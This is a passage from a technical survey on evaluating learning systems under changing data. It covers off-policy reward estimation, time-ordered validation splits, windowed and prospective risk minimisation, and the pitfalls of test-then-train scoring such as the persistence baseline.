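Average reward over an unlimited run is unaffected by any finite number of rounds, a serious limitation that Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. If two learners are identical except that one tosses only the first coin for its first 10,000 rounds, they get the same score.

Kumar and colleagues mention one remedy, a second criterion called Blackwell optimality. It requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. A policy that wastes 10,000 rounds does not meet this criterion, because some other policy earns more early on and just as much later.

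They also argue that the second criterion may be unnecessary when computation is limited. To stop behaving badly after 10,000 rounds, the learner with the bad start has to keep track of time, which takes at least 10,000 distinct internal states. It can never return to those states, or it would repeat the bad behaviour. If extra capacity always improves performance, another learner could use those states to earn a higher average reward, so the learner with the bad start is not optimal.

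They offer this as an intuition rather than a proof, and it has little practical use. A memory of just 32 bits has about 4.3 billion states, so 10,000 wasted states are only 0.0002% of them. The argument shows that the wasteful learner is not exactly optimal, but no experiment would detect the difference, and the argument doesn't help rank two imperfect learners.

Cumulative reward over a fixed number of rounds does reflect a bad start. With coins replaced every 1,000 rounds, the wasteful learner gets about 1,580 fewer heads than the one that picks the better coin within 50 rounds. This total stays the same however long the run, but the average shortfall drops from 0.16 heads per round after 10,000 rounds to 0.0016 after a million. Whether the shortfall matters depends on how long the learner will be used, and choosing a horizon makes that length explicit.

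A finite horizon may end before a learner that starts slowly has made up the reward it lost early on, as in the comparison of P and Q over 150 rounds. It also leaves out the future value of what the learner has learned by the end, so exploring in the last rounds appears to have no benefit. Reporting cumulative reward at several horizons, along with the reward per round over the final part of the run, can reduce both problems.

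### Testing on live systems

Computing any of these scores requires the learner's actual rewards, and the most direct way to get them is to run the learner. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed systems should keep learning, and list the effects of a system's own actions as one source of non-stationarity. For example, a recommender that keeps suggesting certain content changes what its users like.

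The ride-hailing company Lyft, for example, matches riders with drivers using an algorithm that learns as it runs. Every match moves a driver, which changes the matches that are possible next. If Lyft assigned half its riders to a new algorithm and half to the old one, both would draw on the same drivers, so each would affect the other's results.

Lyft therefore used switchback experiments, in which a whole market alternates between the two algorithms over successive periods. As in mini-batching, the start of each period still reflects the previous algorithm's choices, so each period must be much longer than these effects last. Behdin and colleagues report that the new algorithm brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

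### Estimating reward from logged data

Live tests are expensive and sometimes unethical, so developers would like to score a new learner on records of an old one. This is easy in a prediction task, because each record contains the right answer for checking any prediction. But a record of a recommendation shows only whether the user clicked the article the old system displayed.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, use a method called replay, which goes through the records in order:

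1. Show the new learner the information about the user, but not the logged action or reward.
2. Ask the learner which article it would display.
3. If the old system displayed the same article, reveal the click or its absence, let the learner update, and count the reward.
4. Otherwise, skip the record, without letting the learner update.

The average reward over the counted records estimates what the learner would have earned live. On data from Yahoo's front page, Li and colleagues found that replay agreed well with live tests. The estimate is unbiased if the old system picked articles uniformly at random and the events are i.i.d., conditions stated in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). With $K$ actions, replay uses only about one record in $K$, according to *contextual* (2018), a guide to a software package for bandit experiments.

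Importance weighting uses records from an old system that did not choose uniformly. Each record $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, which is the probability that the new policy would take the logged action for that user, divided by the probability with which the old system took it. If $r_i$ is the logged reward and there are $n$ records, the estimated reward per round is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n}{n}$$

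Suppose the old system showed article B to 5% of 10,000 users, 50 of those 500 users clicked, and the new policy always shows B. Each click gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, so the estimated click rate for the new policy is 1,000/10,000, or 10%, which is correct.

This estimate has a high variance. Its standard error in this example is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points if the new policy had run live for 10,000 users. Matching the live test's precision would take about 22 times as many records. If the old system had shown B to only 0.5% of users, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and if it had never shown B, the method would give no information about B. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) reduces the variance by fitting a flexible model of how weighted rewards depend on the old system's probabilities, instead of using the raw weights.

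The problem grows when actions have lasting effects, because the old system's whole sequence of actions must then match the new learner's. If the old system chose between two actions with equal probability, it produced any given sequence of 10 actions once in 1,024 attempts on average, and each match gets a weight of 1,024. Replay avoids such weights only by assuming that past recommendations do not affect later users. If they do, replay scores the new learner on a history that the old system created. Ordinary regret has the same flaw, because it scores the comparator on a history that the learner created.

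Drift causes a different problem for replay, which *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls time acceleration. Replay skips most records, so the learner gets far fewer rounds to adapt before the next change. Suppose the best of 10 articles changes every 1,000 users and a learner needs 50 rounds to find the new one. Searching would take up 5% of its rounds live, but about half in replay, where only about 100 records count between changes. This penalises learners that need more data. The paper suggests that this is probably why a simple algorithm that ignored information about users won a contest scored by replay on Yahoo data.

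Importance weighting is also misleading under drift, because it estimates the reward a policy would have received in the past. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the policy's reward at a chosen future time. One existing method divides the records into periods, estimates the policy's reward in each and extrapolates the trend. With 10 equal periods, the standard error of each estimate is about three times that of an estimate from all the records, and extrapolating from these noisy estimates can introduce a large bias.

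Shimizu and colleagues instead use repeating patterns. To estimate a music recommender's reward next Saturday, their method takes only the records from past Saturdays, multiplies their weights by about seven to make up for the discarded days, and adds a correction from a model of how rewards change over time. The remaining bias is whatever change between past Saturdays and the next one the model fails to predict. In their experiments on synthetic and real recommendation data, the method was substantially more accurate than existing ones. However, it needs a past period that resembles the future one, so it cannot account for a new kind of change. It also scores a fixed policy, so it doesn't measure how much a learner would have gained by adapting.

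## Can risk minimisation and held-out tests be adapted to changing data?

In pure prediction tasks, where a learner's actions do not change what happens next, a developer can keep the simple routine of fitting a model and testing it on held-out data, but has to modify the assumption that both sets come from one fixed distribution.

### Testing on later data

Shuffling can mislead even without drift. In solar power forecasting, the weather at ten o'clock is usually much like the weather at eleven. If a shuffle puts one hour in the test set and the other in the training set, the model trains on data almost identical to part of its test. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) warns of this and describes three alternatives. A chronological hold-out reserves the final period for the test, ideally a full year so that it contains every season. Blocked cross-validation keeps whole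 days or weeks together. This separates most neighbouring hours, but the model may still train on weeks that come after the test week. Rolling-origin evaluation, also called backtesting or walk-forward testing, retrains the model at regular intervals on all earlier data and tests it on the period that follows.

These tests can give very different results on the thousand-round stream, where rule A is correct up to round 600 and rule B afterwards. In the rolling tests below, the developer retrains every 100 rounds and tests on the next 100.

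| Test | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled split | 800 random rounds | 60% |
| Chronological hold-out on the last 200 rounds | Rounds 1 to 800 | 0% |
| Rolling origin | All earlier rounds | 56% |
| Rolling origin | Latest 100 rounds only | 89% |

ERM picks rule A in the first three rows. The hold-out score of 0% is A's true accuracy at the end of the record, and A will keep scoring 0% if B stays in force. The rolling tests score a learner, meaning a schedule of retraining, so they can show that training on recent rounds works better than training on all of them. If the learner retrains after every round, a rolling test becomes test-then-train scoring.

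If the record had ended at round 600, all of these tests would have given 100%. A backtest doesn't assume that the data stay the same, but it still assumes that future changes will resemble past ones.

Time-ordered tests can also measure how quickly a frozen model's performance declines. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti divided their data into time slices and set aside 30% of each slice. They scored a model on the held-out part of each slice in its training period to get a reference level, and on all the data from each later slice. The rate of decay is how quickly the score falls from the reference level as the time since training increases.

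### How much random splits flatter a model

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares two ways of splitting data that a Canadian coast guard ship recorded once a second. Under a random 80:20 split, random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, explained 99% and 98% of the variation in fuel use, against 71 to 80% for four linear models. When the models were trained on the earliest 80% of the record and tested on the rest, the linear models did better than the tree-based ones. In a random split, most test seconds are next to training seconds, so a flexible model can score well by memorising neighbouring readings. Dependence between neighbouring readings could cause the reversal on its own, so the reversal does not prove that the data drifted.

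Several other studies use the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for detecting diseases with an electronic nose, found that the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.12 on average when the test data came from a different period.

On ordinary benchmark datasets, the effect is smaller and less regular. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random cross-validation with walk-forward tests of matching size on 14 datasets with real timestamps. Random cross-validation gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, but a higher AUC on only 57% of the datasets. On 92 foreign-exchange datasets, where past prices are little help in predicting future ones, its AUC was 0.006 lower on average.

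The result can also depend on which days the test covers. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, trained three models to predict clicks on 40.4 million advertisements shown over ten days. For the simplest model, a random split gave an AUC of 0.7455, against 0.7320 on the first day after a five-day training window. When Liu moved the window forward by one day, the gap on the first test day vanished for all three models. The random split had 20% more training data than the first window but only 1% more than the second, so the amount of data may explain part of the original gap. However, the random split's AUCs were still 0.009 to 0.019 higher than those on the third and fourth days after the second window. A fair comparison needs equal training sizes and more than one starting point.

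Shuffling can also make chance results look significant. In a test on pure noise, *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) found that shuffled validation underestimated the standard error by about 28%. Shuffling also raised the Z-statistic, the number of standard errors between a result and zero, from 0.91 to 1.64, which is roughly the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

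The choice of split can also change the ranking of methods. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) collects eight industrial datasets, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times, and compares time-based splits with random splits of the same size. XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank under the time-based splits. TabR, a network that looks up similar training items before it predicts, did relatively better under random splits. *TabReD* also identifies 53 datasets in earlier benchmarks that could contain drift, but only 15 of them had the timestamps needed for a time-based split.

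### Keeping the newest data for training

A developer usually also needs a validation set to compare settings and decide when to stop training. *TabReD* placed this set between the training and test periods, so its models never trained on the newest data before the test.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the latest data for testing and changed only how they split the earlier data into training and validation sets. Choosing the validation items at random, regardless of their order, improved performance by 2.17% on average across 11 methods. Most of the gain seems to come from training on more recent data. In a separate comparison of three methods, removing the gap between the training data and the test period improved performance by 1.62% on average. A further 0.59% came from making the validation set about as distant in time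 from the training data as the test set was.

Cai and Ye then proposed training on the newest data and validating on the oldest. This split gained 2.18%, and its results varied 17% more between repeated runs than those of the original split, compared with 154% more for the random validation split.

This seems to contradict *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, which advises developers to tune settings on time-ordered splits too. But a test set has to estimate future performance accurately, so it must come from a later period than the training data. A validation set only has to identify a good model, so optimistic scores do little harm if they rank the candidates in roughly the right order. The two methods that look up similar past items were among those that improved with the new splits, and with a random validation split, the ranking of all the methods moved closer to their ranking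 on older benchmarks. Part of the reordering in *TabReD* may therefore come from outdated training data.

### Training on recent data only

If the newest items are the most useful, a learner may do better by discarding old ones. Windowed ERM minimises the average loss over only the latest $n$ items. The right $n$ depends on how noisy the data are and how fast they change.

Suppose a mean rises by $d$ per round, and each observation equals the current mean plus noise with standard deviation $s$. A learner estimates the current mean by averaging the latest $n$ observations. The noise adds $s^2/n$ to the expected squared error. The observations are about $n/2$ rounds old on average, so the estimate lags behind by about $dn/2$:

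$$\text{squared error} \approx \frac{s^2}{n} + \left(\frac{dn}{2}\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $n^3 = 2s^2/d^2$. With $s = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, the best window is about 27 rounds:

| Window | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 25 | 25 |

The last row is ordinary ERM on all the data after 1,000 rounds. The best window length is proportional to $(s/d)^{2/3}$, so when drift is eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long, about 7 rounds. The same two-thirds power appeared in the best block length for restarting Hedge, which also balances noise against stale data.

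A learner can also discount old data gradually by giving an observation $i$ rounds old the weight $\lambda^i$, with $\lambda$ slightly below 1. The error is then about $s^2(1-\lambda)/2 + d^2/(1-\lambda)^2$. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.926 and the error is again 0.055, so neither method has an advantage when the drift is steady.

Sudden changes favour shorter windows. On the thousand-round stream, a learner that follows the rule with the better record over the latest 27 rounds makes 14 mistakes after the switch, while a window of one round makes 1. But if a random 20% of the answers were flipped, the one-round window would err 32% of the time between switches, against about 20% for the longer one. A developer can choose the length with a rolling backtest, scoring several windows on past data and keeping the best. That choice is good only while the pace of change stays similar.

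Liu found a version of this trade-off in a common correction that adjusts predicted click probabilities to match recent click rates. Fitting it on the latest 6 hours made the probabilities less accurate in 13 to 17 of 36 cases, depending on the training run. The number fell to 3 to 5 with 12 hours and rose again with 24. The formula above doesn't fully explain this, because even 6 hours contained more than 600,000 advertisements and therefore little noise. A sample of 5% of the advertisements from across the 12 hours gave 88% of the benefit, so covering more hours of the day probably mattered more than the amount of data.

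A test set also has a best length. Suppose a frozen model's error rate is about 10% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and 1,000 labelled items arrive daily. By the same formula, the best estimate of the current error rate uses about the latest 5,600 items, which is less than six days of data. That estimate is typically off by about half a percentage point, and adding older items makes it worse.

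Windows and weights reduce the error caused by change, but a learner can also model the change itself. In the example with the rising mean, it could fit a straight line to the latest $n$ observations and use the line's current value as its estimate. This removes the lag but makes the error from noise about four times as large, $4s^2/n$. The error is about 0.04 with 100 observations, lower than the best window's 0.055, and about 0.004 with 1,000. The line also gives predictions for all future rounds, but they are useful only if the trend continues.

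### Prospective risk

De Silva and colleagues build a theory of learning on this idea. A prospective learner does not choose one predictor. After $t$ rounds, it outputs a sequence $h = (h_1, h_2, \dots)$ with a predictor for every round, including all those still to come. Its prospective risk is the expected long-run average loss of that sequence, given the data so far:

$$R_t(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\limsup_{\tau\to\infty} \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{s=t+1}^{t+\tau} \ell(h_s(X_s), Y_s)\;\Big|\; z_{\le t}\Big]$$

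$z_{\le t}$ stands for the data from the first $t$ rounds, and the limit superior is the highest level to which the running average keeps returning. The expectation requires a probability distribution over whole streams, but regret does not require one. If the data are i.i.d., the best sequence uses the same predictor in every round, and prospective risk is the ordinary risk of that predictor.

In the odd-even example, where the label is 1 with probability 0.2 in odd rounds and 0.8 in even rounds, every predictor that ignores time has a prospective risk of 50%. Predicting 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds reduces the risk to 20%, which is the lowest possible because the remaining errors come from randomness in the labels.

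A learner built to allow for differences between odd and even rounds needs little data to learn this sequence. It runs ERM twice, once on the odd rounds and once on the even. After 20 rounds it has 10 labels of each kind, and each majority label has about a 2% chance of being wrong. Its expected prospective risk is therefore about 0.21. A window doesn't help here. A learner that repeats the latest label errs 68% of the time, because that label always comes from the opposite kind of round.

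### When risk minimisation with a clock succeeds

De Silva and colleagues prove that a version of ERM, which they call prospective ERM, reaches the lowest possible prospective risk as data accumulate. The candidates are now whole sequences of predictors, and the learner chooses

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h}\; \max_{u \le m \le t}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\ell(h_s(x_s), y_s)$$

The maximum over running averages substitutes for the limit superior in the definition of the risk. The starting point $u$ and the set of candidate sequences both grow with $t$. In practice, the learner can use just the average over all past rounds, which makes this ordinary training with time as an extra input.

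The theorem applies to a finite family of possible random processes and has two conditions:

1. The growing set of candidates must eventually contain sequences whose risk is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.
2. For all candidates at once, the largest running average on past data must come ever closer to the long-run future loss.

The second condition, which replaces the i.i.d. assumption, is strong because it requires past performance to eventually reveal future performance. Given suitable candidates, a repeating cycle of bounded length satisfies this condition, even if the learner does not know the length. The amount of data needed then grows at most in proportion to the cycle's length. In general, however, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a developer cannot use it to determine how much data is enough.

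It also does not help with a change that has no precedent. At round 600 of the thousand-round stream, "always A" and "A until round 700, then B" both fit the past perfectly, as does every other sequence that uses A up to round 600, so the data cannot be used to identify the one that switches at the right time.

### What the experiments found

To test prospective ERM, De Silva and colleagues made streams from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) that switched between four tasks every 10 rounds. Each task used three to five of the ten image classes and relabelled them, so the same image could have label 4 in one task and label 1 in the next. Random guessing is wrong 74.2% of the time. Without knowing the current round, even a model that recognised every image perfectly would be wrong about 35% of the time, assuming the classes within each task are equally common, because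 six of the ten classes have two different labels.

Their learner was a neural network that also received the round number, encoded as sine and cosine waves. They trained it on the first $t$ rounds of a stream and used a chronological hold-out, measuring its average loss on the remaining rounds, up to a total of 50,000, without further updates. As $t$ grew, the network's risk approached the lowest possible level. ERM on all past data and two methods that update a network as data arrive did far worse. On a simpler stream whose labels flipped every 20 rounds, the prospective learner's risk fell to zero, where chance is 0.5.

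The test put the two updating methods at a disadvantage because they are meant to keep learning, but it froze each network at round $t$ and applied it to all later rounds. Their high prospective risk shows that their latest predictor does poorly over the long term if left unchanged. It does not show that their losses would have been as high if they had kept updating.

Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025) found in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* that the encoding of time has to suit the kind of change. Waves worked best on a repeating stream, while powers of the round number ($t$, $t^2$, $t^3$ and so on) worked best on a stream with a linear trend but poorly on the repeating one. The developer therefore needs some idea of the pattern in advance. The network needed about 250 samples when it could train repeatedly on stored data, and nearly ten times as many when it saw each sample only once.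 They also gave future losses weights that may shrink with distance, so next week's losses can count more than next year's.

The gains on industrial data are much smaller. On the eight *TabReD* datasets, Cai and Ye gave three models the time encoded as waves with yearly, monthly, weekly and daily periods. Performance improved by 0.54% on average, and two of the models gained 0.3% or less. Supplying the date and time as plain numbers made the models slightly worse. The image streams were built so that no model could do well without knowing the time, whereas in real data the other inputs may already carry much of the same information.

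In *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (2025), Bai, Acharyya and colleagues extended the theory to learners whose actions affect what they encounter. They tested it on a track of seven cells with two food patches three cells apart. Food appeared at the patches in turn and then dwindled, so a good forager had to leave one patch before its food ran out. Three standard reinforcement learning algorithms reached the best strategy only when given the time as an input, and even then they needed orders of magnitude more steps than the prospective learner. The food followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when change is less regular.

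### Committing now or correcting later

Prospective risk scores a plan made at one moment, while regret scores a learner that receives feedback after every round and can update its predictions. The difference matters most when the stream is predictable one step ahead but not far ahead. In another of De Silva and colleagues' examples, each label differs from the previous one with probability 0.9. A learner that sees each label before predicting the next errs 10% of the time. One that has to commit to all its predictions now errs 50% of the time in the long run, because the labels it has seen barely help predict distant ones. If each round's loss counts for 10% less than the previous round's, the lowest possible prospective risk is 0.357, since the first few rounds are still somewhat predictable.

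| Stream | Long-run error, committing now | Long-run error, correcting every round |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-even labels | 20% | 20% |
| Labels that flip with probability 0.9 | 50% | 10% |
| Rule A until round 600, then B for good, with the plan made at round 600 from the rule that fits so far | 100% | 0% |

The first row assumes that both learners use the time. A learner that corrects itself without using the time may still do badly, as the one that repeats the latest label does. A learner should both use the time and correct itself when the stream allows it.

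De Silva and colleagues argue that a learner must model every way in which the data vary to minimise its long-run future loss, or prospective risk. They argue that a learner that minimises only its current loss need not represent how the data change. A developer who can easily update the model may not need it to represent these changes, and prospective risk would count errors in the distant future that an update would prevent.

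Click prediction is close to the correcting case, because most clicks follow soon after an advertisement appears. Estimating delivery times is similar, since the courier arrives within hours. Lending is closer to the committing case, because a bank may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and must decide on thousands of other loans in the meantime. A medical device whose software is fixed at the factory is committed for its whole working life.

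Many systems fall between the two. If a company retrains its model once a month, each version stays in use for about 30 days, and the relevant loss is the average over those days. A rolling-origin test with monthly retraining estimates this loss directly, provided that each training set contains only the labels that would have arrived by the time of retraining.

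## How does test-then-train scoring work, and when does it mislead?

Test-then-train scoring is a rolling test that retrains the learner after every round. The learner predicts each item's label, the evaluator records the loss, and the learner then trains on the item. This method is also called prequential evaluation, short for "predictive sequential", and neural network researchers usually call it online accuracy. Because each item is used for both testing and training, the evaluator needs no separate test set and the learner can train on all the data.

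Test-then-train scoring is a practical way to measure cumulative reward. If each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0, the accuracy after $t$ rounds is the cumulative reward divided by $t$. On a fixed stream, a learner with higher accuracy has lower regret against a common comparator.

### Whole history, window or fading factor

An evaluator has to decide how much of the past to average over. Let $c_k$ be the learner's loss in round $k$. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2013), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, compare an average over the whole history, an average over a sliding window of the latest $w$ rounds, and an average with a fading factor $\alpha$ slightly below 1:

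$$P(t) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} c_k \qquad P_w(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=t-w+1}^{t} c_k \qquad P_\alpha(t) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{t}\alpha^{t-k}c_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{t}\alpha^{t-k}}$$

The fading factor $\alpha$ gradually reduces the weight of old losses. In each round, the evaluator multiplies the sum of losses and the sum of weights by $\alpha$, then adds the new loss to the first sum and 1 to the second. The average is the first sum divided by the second. This method doesn't require storing old losses, whereas a sliding window requires keeping the last $w$ losses in memory.

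On the thousand-round stream, the accuracy of the frozen learner, which always uses rule A, depends heavily on the average:

| After round | Whole history | Last 100 rounds | Fading factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 650 | 92.3% | 50% | 60.4% |
| 700 | 85.7% | 0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0% | 1.8% |

The 85.7% at round 700 correctly reflects the learner's 600 right answers out of 700. It is a very poor guide to the learner's current state, since every answer in the last 100 rounds was wrong. The tracking learner's accuracy is 99.9% over the whole history and 99% over the last 100 rounds.

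Long averages can also mislead an operator who has to pick a learner for the next rounds. At round 1,000 the whole-history average still favours rule A, as ERM does, and a significance test over the same rounds adds to the error. McNemar's test, which Gama and colleagues use to compare two learners, counts only the rounds in which exactly one of them is wrong. If only A is wrong in $n_A$ rounds and only B in $n_B$, the statistic is $(n_A - n_B)^2/(n_A + n_B)$, and a value above about 6.6 is significant at the 1% level. Over all 1,000 rounds it is 40 in A's favour, but over the last 100 it is 100 in B's favour. In an experiment on simulated drift, Gama and colleagues found that once the whole-history statistic had risen above the threshold, it never fell back below it. Windows and fading factors solved that problem, but different fading factors led to different conclusions about significance.

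Shorter windows react faster but are noisier, because they contain fewer items. A fading factor $\alpha$ has an equivalent window of $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ rounds, or 199 for $\alpha = 0.99$ (Prati and de Faria, 2026, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*). The two have the same sampling noise and the same average data age, 99 rounds, but they respond differently to a sudden change. At round 700, the 199-round window still scores the frozen learner at 49.7%, against 36.5% with the fading factor. By round 800, the window's score is 0%, while the fading average is still 13.4% because it never fully drops the old rounds.

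A short window may also contain no examples of a rare class. If 1% of card payments are fraudulent and the frauds are independent, a window of 100 payments contains no fraud 37% of the time, and the share of frauds caught is then undefined. Reducing that chance below 5% takes a window of at least 299 payments. Real frauds may come in bursts, which makes windows without fraud much more common. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, a bursty class made up about 8% of the items, yet 57.6% of windows of 60 items had none of it, compared with less than 1% expected if arrivals were independent.

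The choice of average also matters for drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a learner's error rate climbs. Gama and colleagues tested one detector with each average, using four simulated streams, each with one abrupt drift, and two versions of a decision tree that grows as data arrive. With the whole-history average, the detector missed the drift in seven of the eight combinations of stream and tree, and took about 19,700 items to detect it in the eighth. With a fading factor of 0.997, it detected the drift in every combination, with average delays of about 490 to 3,600 items.

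### Periodic held-out tests and the convergence theorem

The main alternative is a periodic held-out test, in which the evaluator regularly tests the current predictor on items that the learner never trains on. If she tests the frozen learner every 200 rounds on fresh items from the current distribution, it scores 100% after rounds 200, 400 and 600, and 0% after rounds 800 and 1,000, which are its true accuracies at those moments. The difficulty is keeping the test set fresh. If she reused a test set from the first 200 rounds, the frozen learner would score 100% to the end, and the tracking learner would score 0% from round 800 onwards, even though it is always right on the stream in those rounds.

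Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, note that a periodic test can miss a short-lived change between tests. They recommend periodic testing only when both the data distribution and the model are known to be stable, and test-then-train scoring otherwise. They also found that five papers had reported accuracies from 66.8% to 80.3% for the same type of decision tree on the same forest-cover data. They attribute such gaps to differing evaluation strategies and unspecified details.

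The choice matters much less on stationary data. Gama and colleagues prove that the held-out error and all three test-then-train averages converge to the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any predictor could have. The proof assumes independent items from a stationary distribution and a consistent learner, one whose error rate approaches the Bayes error as it sees more data. The average of the learner's error rates then approaches the Bayes error too.

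With a fixed window or fading factor, convergence is only approximate. If the Bayes error is 14%, as on one of their simulated streams, a fading average with $\alpha = 0.99$ keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, however long the stream is.

The whole-history average approaches the limit from above because it includes errors the learner made before it had much data. Suppose the learner's error rate exceeds the Bayes error by $1/\sqrt{i}$ in round $i$. Averaged over $n$ rounds, the excess is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, twice the current excess. If the Bayes error is 14%, then after 10,000 rounds the learner's current error rate is 15% and its whole-history average is about 16%. Gama and colleagues therefore call this average pessimistic. It overestimates the current predictor's error, but it measures cumulative loss exactly, because cumulative loss counts early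 mistakes in full.

The theorem does not cover drift, dependence between items, or learners too simple to reach the Bayes error. Under drift, the accuracy estimates may not converge to the same value. If the two rules of the thousand-round stream alternated forever in long stretches, the frozen learner's accuracy over the last 100 rounds would keep moving between 100% and 0%, while its whole-history average would tend to a value in between.

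### Repeating the last label

Dependence between items causes a more serious problem, because a learner can score well without using the inputs. Bifet, Read and colleagues showed in *Pitfalls in benchmarking data stream classification and how to avoid them* (2013) that many leading stream classifiers did worse on real data than a naive method that used only the order of the labels. The simplest such method, persistence, predicts that each label will be the same as the last one.

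The best-known case is the Electricity dataset, which has 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market between 1996 and 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. A price above that average is usually still above it half an hour later. Always predicting the more common label is 58% accurate, while repeating the previous label, known as persistence, is 85.3% accurate. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues collected 18 published results on this dataset in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data* (2014). Only 6 beat persistence, and one of those came from a subset of the data.

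They propose a correction, the kappa-temporal statistic:

$$\kappa_{\text{per}} = \frac{p - p_{\text{per}}}{1 - p_{\text{per}}}$$

Here $p$ is the learner's accuracy and $p_{\text{per}}$ is the accuracy of persistence. A perfect learner scores 1, and a learner no better than persistence scores 0 or less. On the Electricity data, an accuracy of 88% gives a score of 0.18, and 76.6%, one of the published results, gives −0.59. The older kappa statistic has the same form, but its baseline is a random shuffle of the learner's own predictions. Persistence gets a kappa of about 0.70 on this dataset, which would normally be considered good.

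Kappa-temporal has the opposite weakness when one class is very common. In a dataset of 2,536 days in Texas, about 97% had normal ozone levels, and persistence was right about 95% of the time. A learner that always predicts "normal" has a kappa-temporal of about 0.4 but an ordinary kappa of 0. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore recommend the geometric mean of the two statistics, with negative values set to zero, so that a learner must beat both baselines to get a positive score.

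Test-then-train accuracy can also rise when part of the learner is broken. Some stream learners have a drift detector that discards the current model after an alarm and starts training again. Žliobaitė and colleagues replaced the detector with one that raised alarms at random. On the Electricity data and on forest-cover data in geographical order, accuracy rose with the frequency of the false alarms, and the random detector gave higher accuracy than the real one. A model that has just restarted has trained only on the latest few items, so it mostly predicts their labels, much as persistence does. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove both the drift and the dependence, false alarms lowered the accuracy.

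Some recent papers still leave out the persistence baseline. For example, Du (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation*, added a memory of similar past examples to a small neural network, which raised its final test-then-train accuracy on the Electricity data from 83.3% to as much as 84.5%. Persistence scores higher, at 85.3%.

### Classifying images without using them

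Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, found the same problem in two large image streams, both ordered by time. CGLM has about 460,000 landmark photographs in 10,788 classes. CLOC has 39 million Flickr photographs, and the task is to predict which of about 700 regions each one comes from.

Hammoud and colleagues first tested a "blind" classifier that ignores the images and predicts the most common label among the last few. On CGLM it worked best with only the last label, reaching 50% online accuracy, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC it used the last 10 labels and reached 17%. Networks trained on CLOC in the ordinary way reach 10 to 20% held-out accuracy, according to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024). Photographs of the same place arrive in bursts, presumably because people upload several at a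 time.

They then built a neural network that would exploit these bursts. OverAdapt starts from a network that has already trained on a billion Instagram images, keeps all of it fixed except the last layer, and trains that layer on the newest images only. On CGLM, it beat the best earlier method by more than 30 points of online accuracy. Hammoud and colleagues also gave it a past-data test, which measures accuracy on earlier parts of the stream, and compared it with a network that trained all its layers on random draws from all past images:

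| | CGLM, online | CGLM, past data | CLOC, online | CLOC, past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverAdapt | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Whole network, random past images | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

Fast adaptation could have caused the low scores on past data. To test this, Hammoud and colleagues proposed near-future accuracy, which skips the next $S$ items and tests the learner on the one after them. After the learner trains on the items up to round $t$, the evaluator tests the resulting predictor $h_t$ on item $t+1+S$ and averages the results as before. With $S = 0$, this is ordinary online accuracy.

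They set $S$ to the smallest shift at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, which is 256 images on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC. Both shifts are less than 0.1% of the stream, so the distribution should have had little time to drift.

The shift reversed the ranking. The two networks that trained only on the newest images, OverAdapt and a version that updated all its layers, lost about 70 points on CGLM and 20 or more on CLOC. The networks that trained on random past images scored about the same as before, well above the other two. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that networks that retain well also adapt well, and that high online accuracy had hidden this.

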